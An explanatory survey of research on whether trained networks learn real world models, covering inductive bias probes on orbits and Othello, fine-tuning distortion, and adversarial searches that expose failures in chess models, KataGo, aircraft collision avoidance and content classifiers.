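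The restriction to finite automata, which Vafa and colleagues acknowledge, is more serious. The evaluator has to know the true states and rules, and each move must have one certain outcome, which isn't the case in medicine or weather. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) comes closer to such domains by using systems that move at random between four hidden states and emit symbols that give only partial information about the current state. The history of symbols determines the probability of each hidden state, and two histories are equivalent if they give the same probabilities. The paper scores prediction, probe accuracy, changes over time and the effect of edits separately, because a network can pass one test and fail another.

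A third objection is that people's mental maps are inconsistent too. *Metric information in cognitive maps* describes a 2017 experiment in which Warren and colleagues had people explore a virtual hedge maze with two invisible wormholes. Each wormhole moved walkers to another part of the maze and turned them by 90 degrees. Only one of the 50 participants reported noticing anything odd. In *Route selection in non-Euclidean virtual environments*, Muryy and Glennerster (2021) found that people could usually take the shortest route between remembered objects in an impossible maze, although an earlier study had found that people made large pointing errors there.

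*Spatial memory distortions for the shapes of walked paths* cites studies in which people's memories of familiar places, which contain no wormholes, broke basic rules of geometry, such as the rule that a direct path is never longer than one through a third point. In *Mental Representations of Impossible Non-Euclidean Environments*, McAvan and McNamara (2026) compare impossible mazes to the hostile inputs programmers use to break their own software. Targeted evaluations are based on the same idea.

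These experiments are a good reason not to judge a network by how strange its reconstructed map looks, since people can navigate well with mental maps that can't be drawn on flat paper. But the compression and distinction tests depend only on which turns are legal, not on distances or angles, and the people in the impossible mazes usually had those connections right. The comparison with people would excuse the errors of the networks trained on shortest routes only if a single detour also made people who knew a city well start turning into streets that don't exist.

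## What does a model carry over to a new task?

People who know a city can use that knowledge for more than finding routes. If you told them some addresses were noisy and others quiet, they would assume a corner is equally noisy whichever way they walk to it. A network trained on taxi routes might predict different noise levels for the same corner depending on the route, so how it learns the new task is evidence about its map. This also matters in practice because developers often adapt foundation models to new tasks by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples.

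*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test based on this idea, called the inductive bias probe. Many functions can fit the same few examples, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to learn some of them rather than others. If a model has learned the states of a domain, it should tend to learn functions that depend only on the state. Unlike a linear probe, the test uses only the model's outputs.

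### How the probe works

Imagine an agent on a line of five positions that can step left, step right or stay where it is. Its history is a list of moves, and its state is its current position. The evaluator then does the following:

1. Toss a coin for each position to decide whether its label is 0 or 1.
2. Draw 100 histories and give each one the label of the position where it ends.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model on these 100 examples.
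4. Have the copy label new histories.
5. Repeat with new coin tosses and a new copy of the original model, 100 times in total.

The evaluator doesn't count correct labels, because a small data set can leave some states without one. Instead, the probe compares the labels that each copy gives to pairs of histories. Let m_D be the model after fine-tuning on data set D, and let φ(x) be the state that history x leads to. The scores for respecting state (R-IB) and distinguishing state (D-IB) are

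R-IB = P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′))

D-IB = 1 − P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)).

These scores resemble compression and distinction, but they measure what the model learns next rather than which moves it allows. Both scores are needed. A model that labels everything 1 has a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of 0. A model that labels at random has a D-IB of 0.5, the same as a perfect model's, because it gives two different positions the same label half the time. Its R-IB, also 0.5, distinguishes it from a perfect model. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that a perfect model gets 1 on both.

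Planets need a more general version, because two orbits almost never reach exactly the same state. The evaluator has to decide how similar two predictions should be when the states are merely similar, and uses an oracle for this. The oracle is a simple learner that receives the true state instead of the history. For each data set, it picks the function of the state that best fits the examples, from a family that the evaluator allows. With squared error as the measure, the similarity of a learner's predictions for two inputs is

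I(x, x′) = −E_D[(m_D(x) − m_D(x′))²],

where E_D is the average over data sets. The evaluator calculates this for the oracle and the model, sorts the pairs of inputs by the oracle's value, and checks whether the model's average in each group matches it.

### Good orbits, bad forces

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. Each system had a star and up to ten planets, with positions recorded every week or every six months. They divided each axis into 7,000 bins between −50 and 50 astronomical units (1 AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun), and each bin became a token. On held-out solar systems, the network predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999.

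They then made 100 small data sets in which the output was a linear function of the Newtonian state (the two masses and the planet's position and velocity relative to the star). The fine-tuned networks did not extrapolate like the oracle, and often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

The researchers also tested force directly. Newton's law gives the force between a planet of mass m₁ and a star of mass m₂ at distance r as

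F = G m₁m₂ / r².

After fine-tuning on the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system, the network predicted the force at the other points badly. An oracle that used the forces at the two most similar labelled states did well with the same amount of data.

Next, they fine-tuned the network to predict the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems and applied symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. They did this for five samples of solar systems.

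| Sample | Formula that best fits the network's predictions, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance, whereas symbolic regression on the oracle's predictions recovered Newton's law every time. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. This slightly overstates the result, because symbolic regression always returns some formula, and if the predictions are mostly noise, the formula will change from sample to sample. The result is good evidence that the network didn't use Newton's law, but weak evidence that it used a different law for each sample.

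Under Newton's laws, a planet's path around a much heavier star hardly depends on the planet's mass, so one might also object that the network had no way to infer the masses. This is a fair objection to the test with 100 data sets, where the oracle received the masses and the network did not. It matters less for the force tests. For our solar system, the researchers scaled the forces on each planet so that the largest was 1, which cancels the masses. In the larger test, they included two labelled forces from every system they tested.

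They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion does depend on both masses, and fine-tuned it on two points from each orbit it would have to complete. It still did poorly, and the formula that best fit its predicted forces was m₁/exp(r).

### Othello and the line

Vafa and colleagues ran the yes-or-no version of the probe on the line of positions and on Othello, using five types of network. After pretraining on lists of moves, every network's top prediction was legal 100% of the time on the line and more than 99% of the time in Othello.

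On the line, scores fell as the number of positions rose from two to five. With five positions, the best network was an LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time. It scored 0.78 for respecting state and 0.92 for distinguishing it. The transformer did worst, with scores of 0.48 and 0.68.

In Othello, two random games that reach the same board almost always contain the same moves in a different order, so a network could score well just by detecting which moves had occurred. The test therefore used 210 ten-move openings that all consist of the same moves. The table gives the scores for networks fine-tuned from random parameters and, after the arrow, for pretrained networks. The last column shows their accuracy after learning a separate task, judging which player has more discs.

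| Network | Respecting state | Distinguishing state | Accuracy on the disc task |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 | 75.5% → 79.2% |
| LSTM | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 | 78.6% → 90.1% |
| Transformer | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 | 75.4% → 95.6% |
| Mamba | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 | 81.6% → 93.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 | 82.1% → 97.0% |

The pretrained networks clearly carried something useful over to the disc task. With pretraining, the transformer's wrong answers fell from about 25% to 4%. But on the probe, the pretrained transformer scored no better than the untrained one at respecting state, and worse at distinguishing between states.

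Vafa and colleagues say that networks with better probe scores transfer better. They combine the two scores into a ratio, R-IB/(1 − D-IB), and report correlations between 0.46 and 0.97 with performance on three new tasks. They leave out the signs of these correlations, and their figures imply that a higher ratio went with a larger error on all three tasks, which is the opposite of what they claim.

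The main cause is the untrained RNN. Its labels were so erratic that its D-IB was 0.99, which makes its ratio about 23, while the other networks' ratios lie between 1.4 and 4.5. It was also by far the worst at judging who had more discs along the edges, the task with the correlation of 0.97. Without it, that correlation falls to about 0.4 but still has the wrong sign. Higher R-IB by itself goes with smaller errors on all three tasks, with correlations between −0.53 and −0.75. This is only modest support for the probe, because there were ten networks and pretraining tended to improve both R-IB and transfer.

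### Grouping states by their next moves

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were treating different states as one when those states allowed the same moves. Positions 2, 3 and 4 on the line do, and different Othello boards can too. To check, they calculated D-IB separately for pairs of states with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. The transformer in Othello scored 0.46 on pairs with the same legal moves and 0.63 on the others. All five types of network scored lower on pairs with the same legal moves, both in Othello and on the line.

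They also fine-tuned networks to draw the board. The drawings often had discs of the wrong colour, but the legal moves were frequently the same as on the true board. Discs that don't affect which moves are legal are of little immediate use in predicting only the next move, so the gap that weakened single-move tests in cumulative Connect-4 seems to have shaped what these networks learned.

In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) traced this pattern to the training signal by measuring how different parts of it affected an Othello network's representation of each square. The error on the next move directly trained the network to represent squares that affect which moves are legal, but had no detectable effect on how it represented the other squares.

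Linear probes could still read the currently irrelevant squares better than chance, though less well than the relevant ones. This is because later predictions draw on information computed at earlier moves, so training on later moves also improves the earlier representations. The network also uses the same parameters throughout the game, so what it learns about a square when that square matters helps it represent the square at other times. The grouping is therefore a tendency, and the network keeps some information about the rest of the board.

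### Kepler or Newton?

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) accept that the orbit network missed Newton's law, and they first blame the 7,000 bins. Each bin starts with its own random list of 768 numbers, called its embedding, so the network has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501.

Liu and colleagues looked for a direction in the trained network's embeddings that tracked position, and the best fit had an R² of only about 0.86. If all bins count equally, this corresponds to a typical error of about 11 AU, more than Saturn's distance from the Sun. Points on a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds, which is too imprecise a map for calculating 1/r².

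But the network must have had something better, or it couldn't have predicted positions so accurately. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the map might exist in a nonlinear form, which their linear method would miss.

In smaller experiments with sine waves, they found that the quality of the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 D^(−1.15) V^(1.33),

where D is the amount of training data and V is the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Fewer bins help, but they also make each position less precise.

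Using plain numbers for the coordinates avoids the problem, but small errors then grow when the network feeds its own predictions back in, and the simulated planets crash into the star or fly away. Liu and colleagues added random noise to past positions during training, which taught the network to correct such errors. With a suitable amount of noise, plain numbers beat the best choice of bins at every data size they tried. Vafa and colleagues had found that bins worked better, and Liu and colleagues also found this in some cases with large data sets when they left out the noise.

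Even with plain coordinates, the network didn't represent force precisely until Liu and colleagues limited how far back it could look. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's law implies approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM r(t)Δt² / |r(t)|³,

where r is the planet's position relative to the star and M is the star's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one adds the star's pull. If M is known, two positions are enough to predict the next. A network with a longer memory can instead fit an ellipse to the whole path and follow it around, as Johannes Kepler did decades before Newton explained orbits by a force.

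Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for both descriptions. The variables for the ellipse were the lengths of its two axes and a vector pointing towards where the planet is closest to the star.

| Positions the network can see | R² for force | R² for ellipse variables |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The longer memory also made long-range predictions more accurate, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Anyone choosing between these networks by held-out error over many steps would therefore pick the Keplerian network over the Newtonian one.

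The result for two positions depends on Liu and colleagues' simplification of giving every star the same mass, whereas the masses in the original data varied by a factor of ten. When masses vary, a network would need at least three positions, because two aren't enough to determine how hard an unfamiliar star pulls. Even if a linear probe for force succeeds, the network might still fail the inductive bias probe.

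### Failing to match one world model

The dispute shows that a model can fail to match the evaluator's reference model because it has learned another accurate description. Vafa and colleagues left out the gravitational pull between planets and calculated each path from Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at any time. Every orbit in the training data was therefore an exact ellipse. This is another case of underspecification, because nothing in those data favoured Newton's description over Kepler's.

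Newton's rule and the ellipse predict different paths when planets pull on each other or a spacecraft fires its engine. After an engine burn, Newton's rule works as well as before, but the old ellipse no longer describes the path. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a model that has learned the mechanism can generalize to conditions very unlike its training data. An engine burn would be a good test of this.

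The choice of description can also affect the probe. In the version for a finite number of states, R-IB and D-IB depend only on which histories lead to the same state, so it doesn't matter which variables the model uses to describe that state. The orbit version lacks this advantage because its tasks are linear functions of mass, position and velocity. A model that stored the ellipse and the planet's place on it could have nearly the same information, but the tasks would be complicated functions of its variables, so it would probably need more examples to learn them.

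This doesn't explain the original network's failure, however. Liu and colleagues found precise ellipse variables in networks they had trained on plain coordinates, not in the one that failed. The poor force predictions for our solar system would be surprising even from a network that had learned Kepler's description of orbits well. Once the forces on each planet are scaled, they depend only on the direction and distance of the star, and Kepler's description includes both.

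Finding a known law inside a network also may not show that the network can use the law on other tasks. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports that the frequencies in a network's internal representation of simulated orbits varied with the size of the orbit to the power −1.4991, close to the −1.5 given by Kepler's third law. But any representation that accurately follows a planet will repeat once per orbit, so it will have the right frequency even if the network can't use the law for anything else.

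### Does fine-tuning reveal or disturb what a model learned?

The inductive bias probe changes the model to test it, and the change may damage what the evaluator wants to measure. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared full fine-tuning with training only a new final layer on a frozen network. Across ten image data sets, full fine-tuning raised average in-distribution accuracy from 83% to 85% but lowered out-of-distribution accuracy from 66% to 59%.

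For example, suppose the right answer is always x₁ + x₂, and a pretrained network already calculates the feature b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ with b₁ = b₂ = 1. The new final layer multiplies this feature by v, which starts at 0. In all the new training examples, x₂ is 0. If we train only v, it rises to 1 and the model is right on every input.

If we train everything, b₁ changes too, but b₂ doesn't, because the examples contain no information about x₂. Training stops when v × b₁ = 1. With very small training steps, b₁² − v² stays at 1, so b₁ ends at about 1.27 and v at about 0.79. The model now predicts x₁ + 0.79x₂. It fits the new data perfectly but gives x₂ 21% too little weight everywhere else, even though the original feature was exactly right.

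Kumar and colleagues recommend training the final layer first and then the whole network. This beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1 point in-distribution and 10 points out-of-distribution.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that such damage explains the orbit result. They repeated the experiment and trained a linear probe to read the force from the frozen network. On 50 unfamiliar test sets, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw inputs. After full fine-tuning, the network's own predictions correlated at only 0.05. Speed and distance from the star had also become harder to read from the neurons that changed most.

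This is a serious challenge, but the comparison was not entirely fair to fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data contained stars of only one mass, while the original training data covered a wide range. The researchers also list a learning rate of 0.001 for fine-tuning, which is five times the rate that worked best for Vafa and colleagues and twice the highest they tried. But narrow data can't explain the earlier failure in the 10,000 varied solar systems. The frozen network also didn't yield a clean version of Newton's law. The best formula was 0.1/r² plus a leftover sine term, and a simpler candidate had the force *increasing* with distance.

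Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it was. Internò and colleagues tested networks that simulated a supernova poorly. Linear probes could hardly predict the energy of the gas from these networks, with correlations of about 0.2 or less. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.71, presumably because the extra training had taught the network the task.

The amount of fine-tuning also matters. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the Othello transformer on 10 examples instead of 100, it scored 0.86 for respecting state and 0.36 for distinguishing it. With 500 examples, it scored 0.58 and 0.85.

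Vafa and colleagues define a foundation model as a learning algorithm, so their definition includes the method of adapting the model. This makes sense for a developer who plans to adapt a model in the same way, since any damage done by the adaptation will also affect the finished product. It gives weaker support to claims about what the network had learned before fine-tuning.

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) shows how much can depend on the new task. Park trained a network on seven kinds of geometric question about 5,075 real cities, identified only by number. The network never received their coordinates, but a recognisable world map appeared in its activations. Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the network mainly on one kind of question about them, mixed with some of the original data.

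After training on angles, the network could also use the new cities in the other kinds of question, but after training on distances it could use them only for distances, even though distances to a few known cities are enough to locate a new one. Both versions started from the same network with the same map. An evaluator who had tried training only on distances might have concluded that there was no map.

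## How can an evaluator search for failures?

When an evaluator has no good guess about where a model goes wrong, a program called an adversary can search for failures. It makes only valid moves, but chooses them to create a situation where the model errs. Unlike the inductive bias probe, this method does not change the model.

Suppose a chess model always gives the same reply to the same moves, its opponent has 30 legal moves on every turn, and only one sequence of five opposing moves leads to an illegal reply. There are 30⁵, or about 24 million, such sequences, so random play would find the failure about once in 24 million games. With a score that showed which move led toward the failure at each turn, a search would have to compare only 30 × 5 = 150 moves, but an inaccurate score could make it miss the failure.

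### Steering a chess model into an illegal move

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, tested this on networks that learned chess only from lists of moves. They call a model sound if it chooses a legal move after every legal sequence that leaves at least one legal move. A single illegal choice after such a sequence therefore proves a model unsound.

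Soundness is a weaker standard than recovering the whole world, because the model doesn't have to give every legal move some probability. A model isn't penalized for avoiding legal but bad moves, and the evaluator doesn't have to set a 1% threshold. Soundness is also more realistic. Balogh and Jelasity cite a 1967 result by E. Mark Gold that no learner can be sure of identifying a set of valid sequences exactly from examples alone, even when a finite automaton could describe the set.

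The adversary plays White and the model plays Black. The researchers compared five rules for choosing White's moves:

- *Illegal-move rule:* for each legal move, find the illegal reply to which the model would give the highest probability. Play the move for which that probability is greatest.
- *Board-probe rule:* play the move after which a linear probe makes the largest error in reading the board.
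- *Detour rule:* play the legal move to which the model gives the lowest probability, as Vafa and colleagues did in their harshest Manhattan detours.
- *Random rule:* play any legal move.
- *Model's-choice rule:* play the legal move to which the model gives the highest probability.

The 24 models came from six data sets and four training methods. Three data sets contained random legal games, and three contained games by people or chess programs. One method was ordinary next-token prediction, and another taught the model to spread its probability evenly over the legal options. The other two methods were the same as these, but with a board probe trained together with the model. On held-out games, the models trained on the three largest data sets chose a legal move between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time.

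For each model, the researchers started 1,000 games from ten-move openings in its training data, counting each player's turn as one move. A game counts as a failure if the model makes an illegal move or declares the game over while legal moves remain. The table shows the failure rates for two models trained by ordinary next-token prediction, one on 10 million random games and one on 16 million games between people on the website Lichess. The last two columns show the rates when games start from random openings instead.

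| White's rule | Random-game model | Lichess model | Lichess model, 20 random opening moves | Lichess model, 60 random opening moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal-move | 97% | 39% | 67% | 86% |
| Board-probe | 54% | 6% | 8% | 25% |
| Detour | 52% | 7% | 17% | 37% |
| Random | 67% | 11% | 24% | 50% |
| Model's-choice | 17% | 29% | 20% | 35% |

These two models had almost identical held-out scores, 99.86% for the random-game model and 99.85% for the Lichess model. A random game in the data lasts 97 moves on average, about 48 of them by Black. If mistakes were independent, the random-game model would make at least one in about 7% of such games. Under the illegal-move rule, it made a mistake in 97% of games, and these were usually shorter.

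Not all of these failures are equally serious. About half of the illegal-move rule's successes against the random-game model were false endings. When White used the model's-choice rule against the Lichess model, 21 of the 29 percentage points were false endings. In the Lichess data, 70% of games stop before the rules require it, for instance because a player resigns. Balogh and Jelasity count false endings as rule violations, but a player may resign at any time, so they are weak evidence that the model has the rules wrong. For most models and rules, though, illegal moves outnumbered false endings.

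An elaborate search isn't always necessary. When the Lichess model played both sides from the familiar openings, 43% of its games contained a failure. That is slightly more than the strongest adversary achieved, although a mistake by either side counts in these games.

### Unfamiliar openings and very long games

The Lichess model looks fairly sound from familiar openings because it has learned to play good moves as well as legal ones, and its own moves tend to keep the game close to its training data. Balogh and Jelasity removed this advantage by starting games with random legal moves. The illegal-move rule then made the model fail in 67% of games after 20 random moves, 79% after 40 and 86% after 60. The rules of chess are the same in these positions, so a model that had fully learned them would not be affected.

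The researchers had also removed every game longer than 150 moves from their data, which left another gap that testing on held-out games could not reveal. The Lichess model that learned to spread its probability over all legal options had the best held-out score of the 24, at 99.98%, but it failed in 91% of games against an opponent playing at random. Those games lasted 132 moves on average after the opening, so many of the failures came near or beyond the 150-move limit. Illegal moves and false endings account for only 17 of the 91 percentage points. The rest were presumably outputs that aren't moves, such as a single square followed by a promotion.

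Balogh and Jelasity take the breakdown as a sign that the models don't use an abstract representation of the board, but it may have a simpler cause. These models follow the GPT-2 design, which learns a separate list of numbers for each place in a sequence, and training never adjusts the lists for places that no training game reaches. The researchers also trained 24 models of the LLaMA design, which uses a formula to calculate place in the sequence. Those models were less sound overall, but some could still make legal moves after move 150. The GPT-2 models do fail in long games, but this may reveal little about what they had learned about chess.

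Their other main results don't depend on the design or on the model always choosing its most likely move. When the model instead picked at random among its four most likely tokens, the illegal-move rule's success against the Lichess model rose from 39% to 65%.

### Does the board that a probe reads decide the move?

If a model used the board state that a probe can read to choose its moves, raising the probe's error rate should also produce illegal moves. The board-probe rule raised the probe's error rate well above its usual level, but it was one of the weaker rules at producing illegal moves, and against the Lichess model it did worse than random play.

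The models with jointly trained probes give more direct evidence. On held-out games, the probe in the Lichess model read almost every square correctly. When the board-probe rule drew an illegal move from this model, the move was also illegal on the probe's version of the board 97.7% of the time. Joint training also did little to improve soundness. It lowered the illegal-move rule's success rate from 39% to 35% against the Lichess model and made no real difference against the random-game model.

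Balogh and Jelasity also calculated how the last layer's activations would have to change to improve the move prediction, and how to improve the probe. The two directions were almost perpendicular. We would expect this if the tasks were unrelated, but two random directions in a 768-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular too, so the result adds little to the other evidence.

These results seem to contradict the Othello experiments, where editing the represented board changed the network's moves. However, the chess probes read only the last layer, which produces the next token. The network may have finished using the board by then, so the representation the probe finds there may no longer affect the move. The study therefore leaves open whether an earlier representation of the board does.

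The kind of illegal move can also help show whether the model's picture of the board is wrong. If a model tries to move a piece from an empty square or moves its opponent's piece, that picture must be wrong. Moving a piece that has to stay put to protect the king could come from a wrong picture of the board or from a poor grasp of that restriction. The illegal-move rule produced errors of this ambiguous kind more often than the other adversaries did.

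### Beating superhuman Go programs

The best-known search of this kind targeted a much stronger system, KataGo, which was the strongest public Go program of its time. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid, and a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who will win, with a search through possible continuations. The number of positions it examines before each move is its number of "visits".

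Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries that played only against frozen copies of KataGo. An adversary could run KataGo's network on any position and used it to predict KataGo's replies, but had no access to the network's parameters. Each adversary started from random parameters and, as it improved, faced stronger versions of KataGo.

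The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until it was safe, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

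They repeated the search against this repaired version and found a deeper weakness. The new adversary led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, known as a cyclic group, then surrounded and captured the ring. It won all 1,048 games when the repaired KataGo played without search, and 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a level the researchers estimate to be well above the best human players. It also won 36 of 50 games against the original KataGo at 10 million visits per move, which would take more than an hour on good consumer hardware.

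The adversary beat KataGo but lost to human amateurs, so it was not simply a better player. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. For most of a typical game that KataGo lost, it estimated its own chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and learned to win the same way without a computer's help. He beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since used cyclic groups to beat several other leading programs.

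KataGo is given the board and the legal moves, which the chess models had to infer. Its mistake is about whether a group can survive. Whatever the network uses to judge this works for ordinary groups but fails for rings, so this is a clear case of misapplication. KataGo's developer, lightvector, recalls in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* that the weakness first came to light in about 2020 or 2021, before the search. He also found it in other Go programs. The search added a reliable way to reach such positions in a real game.

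### Why the defences failed

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of the program's training games from positions with cyclic groups. Soon afterwards, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version playing at only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of its games against the same version at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was more of the same training. The second alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against an adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that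 convolutional networks learn a local method of judging groups that fails for large ones.

| Defence | New adversary's method | Visits per move by the defended program | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions in training, December 2023 version | Non-cyclic "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| The same version | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Cyclic positions in training, May 2024 version | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
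| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, continuing from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" method, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. It does this even though its network receives an input that marks such forbidden moves.

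The defences gave some protection. The separately trained adversary won only 4% of its games against the program from the nine rounds when that program used 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, reports that the cyclic adversary's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% at 65,536 visits. Each version in the nine rounds also learned to beat the adversary it had trained against. But small changes to the size of the ring or the stones inside it, which make little difference to a human defender, let the attack succeed again. BERT had shown a similar pattern after retraining on HANS.

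Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that defending against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. The vision transformer result rules out convolution as the only cause of the failures. They suspect self-play, because a program that trains against itself may rarely meet positions that its own style of play avoids.

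Combining convolutional and transformer layers may help a little. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Tseng et al., 2024) reports that a network with both resists a set of known cyclic positions better than a convolutional network of similar size, but is still vulnerable. The mixed network also does better on ladders, long chases in which one player keeps threatening to capture a group. To test this, the researchers froze each network, trained a new output to predict whether the group would escape, and scored it on 166,500 ladders. An earlier version of the paper, *ResTNet* (2024), explains that cyclic groups often cover much of the board, so judging them requires looking at the whole board.

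### Finding the most likely failure

The Go adversary would have been just as successful even if its games had been extremely unlikely. Engineers who test safety systems usually care about likelihood, because almost any system fails if conditions are bad enough. For example, a car can't avoid a collision if an oncoming driver swerves into its lane at the last moment.

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe a search for the most probable path to a failure. The method runs the system in a simulator and chooses the disturbances around it, such as gusts of wind or the actions of other drivers. If xₜ is the disturbance at step t and sₜ is the state, the search looks for the disturbances that maximise

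p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x_T | s_T),

provided that the run ends in a failure. A learning algorithm receives the logarithm of each probability as a reward, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. It also gets a bonus if the run ends in a failure, or a penalty equal to the distance by which it missed one. For example, three disturbances with probabilities of 0.1 each have a combined probability of 0.001. Another path to the same failure might need disturbances with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.01, for a combined 0.0025, so the search would prefer it.

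The researchers applied this to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search controlled how the simulated pilots flew when they weren't following an instruction. It found a near collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. When the researchers sampled two-aircraft encounters at random for the same computing time, they found none.

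One of the three-aircraft failures looks much like a misapplied rule. The aircraft exchange messages in pairs to agree on which will climb and which will descend, which works when there are only two. When there are three, an aircraft that receives conflicting messages normally stays level while the others go around it. In rare cases, all three received conflicting messages and the same instruction, so they kept closing in on one another without gaining vertical separation. The development team already knew of the problem and was working on it.

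A variant of the method runs two systems side by side and looks for cases where only one fails. From 2,700 starting positions, it found 28 paths on which only ACAS X had a near collision and 39 on which only the older system, TCAS, did. This agrees with large random simulations, in which ACAS X reduced the risk by 17% to 54%. A developer could also use this kind of comparison to find what a new version of a model gets wrong that the old one got right.

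The method has since spread to self-driving cars. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network to choose the disturbances, found failures that were more likely to occur than those from the original search, and did so more efficiently.

"Most likely" means most likely according to the simulator. Lee and colleagues found several near collisions in which a pilot suddenly flew towards the other aircraft. They judged these to be even rarer in reality than in their model, because real pilots receive an earlier warning that the simulator left out.

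### Paying people to find confident mistakes

Many domains have no simulator and no rules that a program can check. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) worked on a classifier that detects hate speech on web pages so that companies can avoid advertising there. Suppose 1 page in 1,000 contains hate speech and the classifier is right about 95% of pages of either kind. Among 20,000 random pages, about 20 contain hate speech, and the classifier misses about one of them. To find it, an evaluator would have to read all 20,000 pages and would also find about 1,000 false alarms.

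Evaluators often save effort by checking the cases where the model is least certain, which finds many errors but misses those it makes confidently. Attenberg and colleagues instead paid online workers to find web pages that the classifier would misclassify. A worker earned one cent for every five pages and a bonus of up to 50 cents for an error, with the largest bonuses for the most confident errors.

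The researchers needed several attempts to get the incentives right. In the first version, workers waited up to a few hours for trusted judges to check a page, so they couldn't tell whether they were doing well. The researchers then showed the classifier's answer immediately. Workers responded by submitting harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, which were easier to find than missed hate speech. Some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. Finally, the researchers split the job into one task for missed hate speech and another for false alarms, and rejected pages that didn't fit the task.

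In the final version, the classifier was wrong on 27% of the pages that workers submitted, compared with 9% of pages in a sample spread evenly over its levels of confidence. For a second classifier, which detected adult content, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. These rates show how many pages have to be judged to find each error. They leave out the time workers spent looking for pages, so they don't show that the workers' search took less time overall.

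The more important difference was in the kind of error. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier had called an offensive page harmless with 100% confidence. To check whether these errors were isolated, the researchers trained a new classifier on some of the workers' finds and tested it on others. It did well, so the errors had something in common. But it did poorly on errors from the ordinary sample, which suggests that the two methods found different weaknesses.

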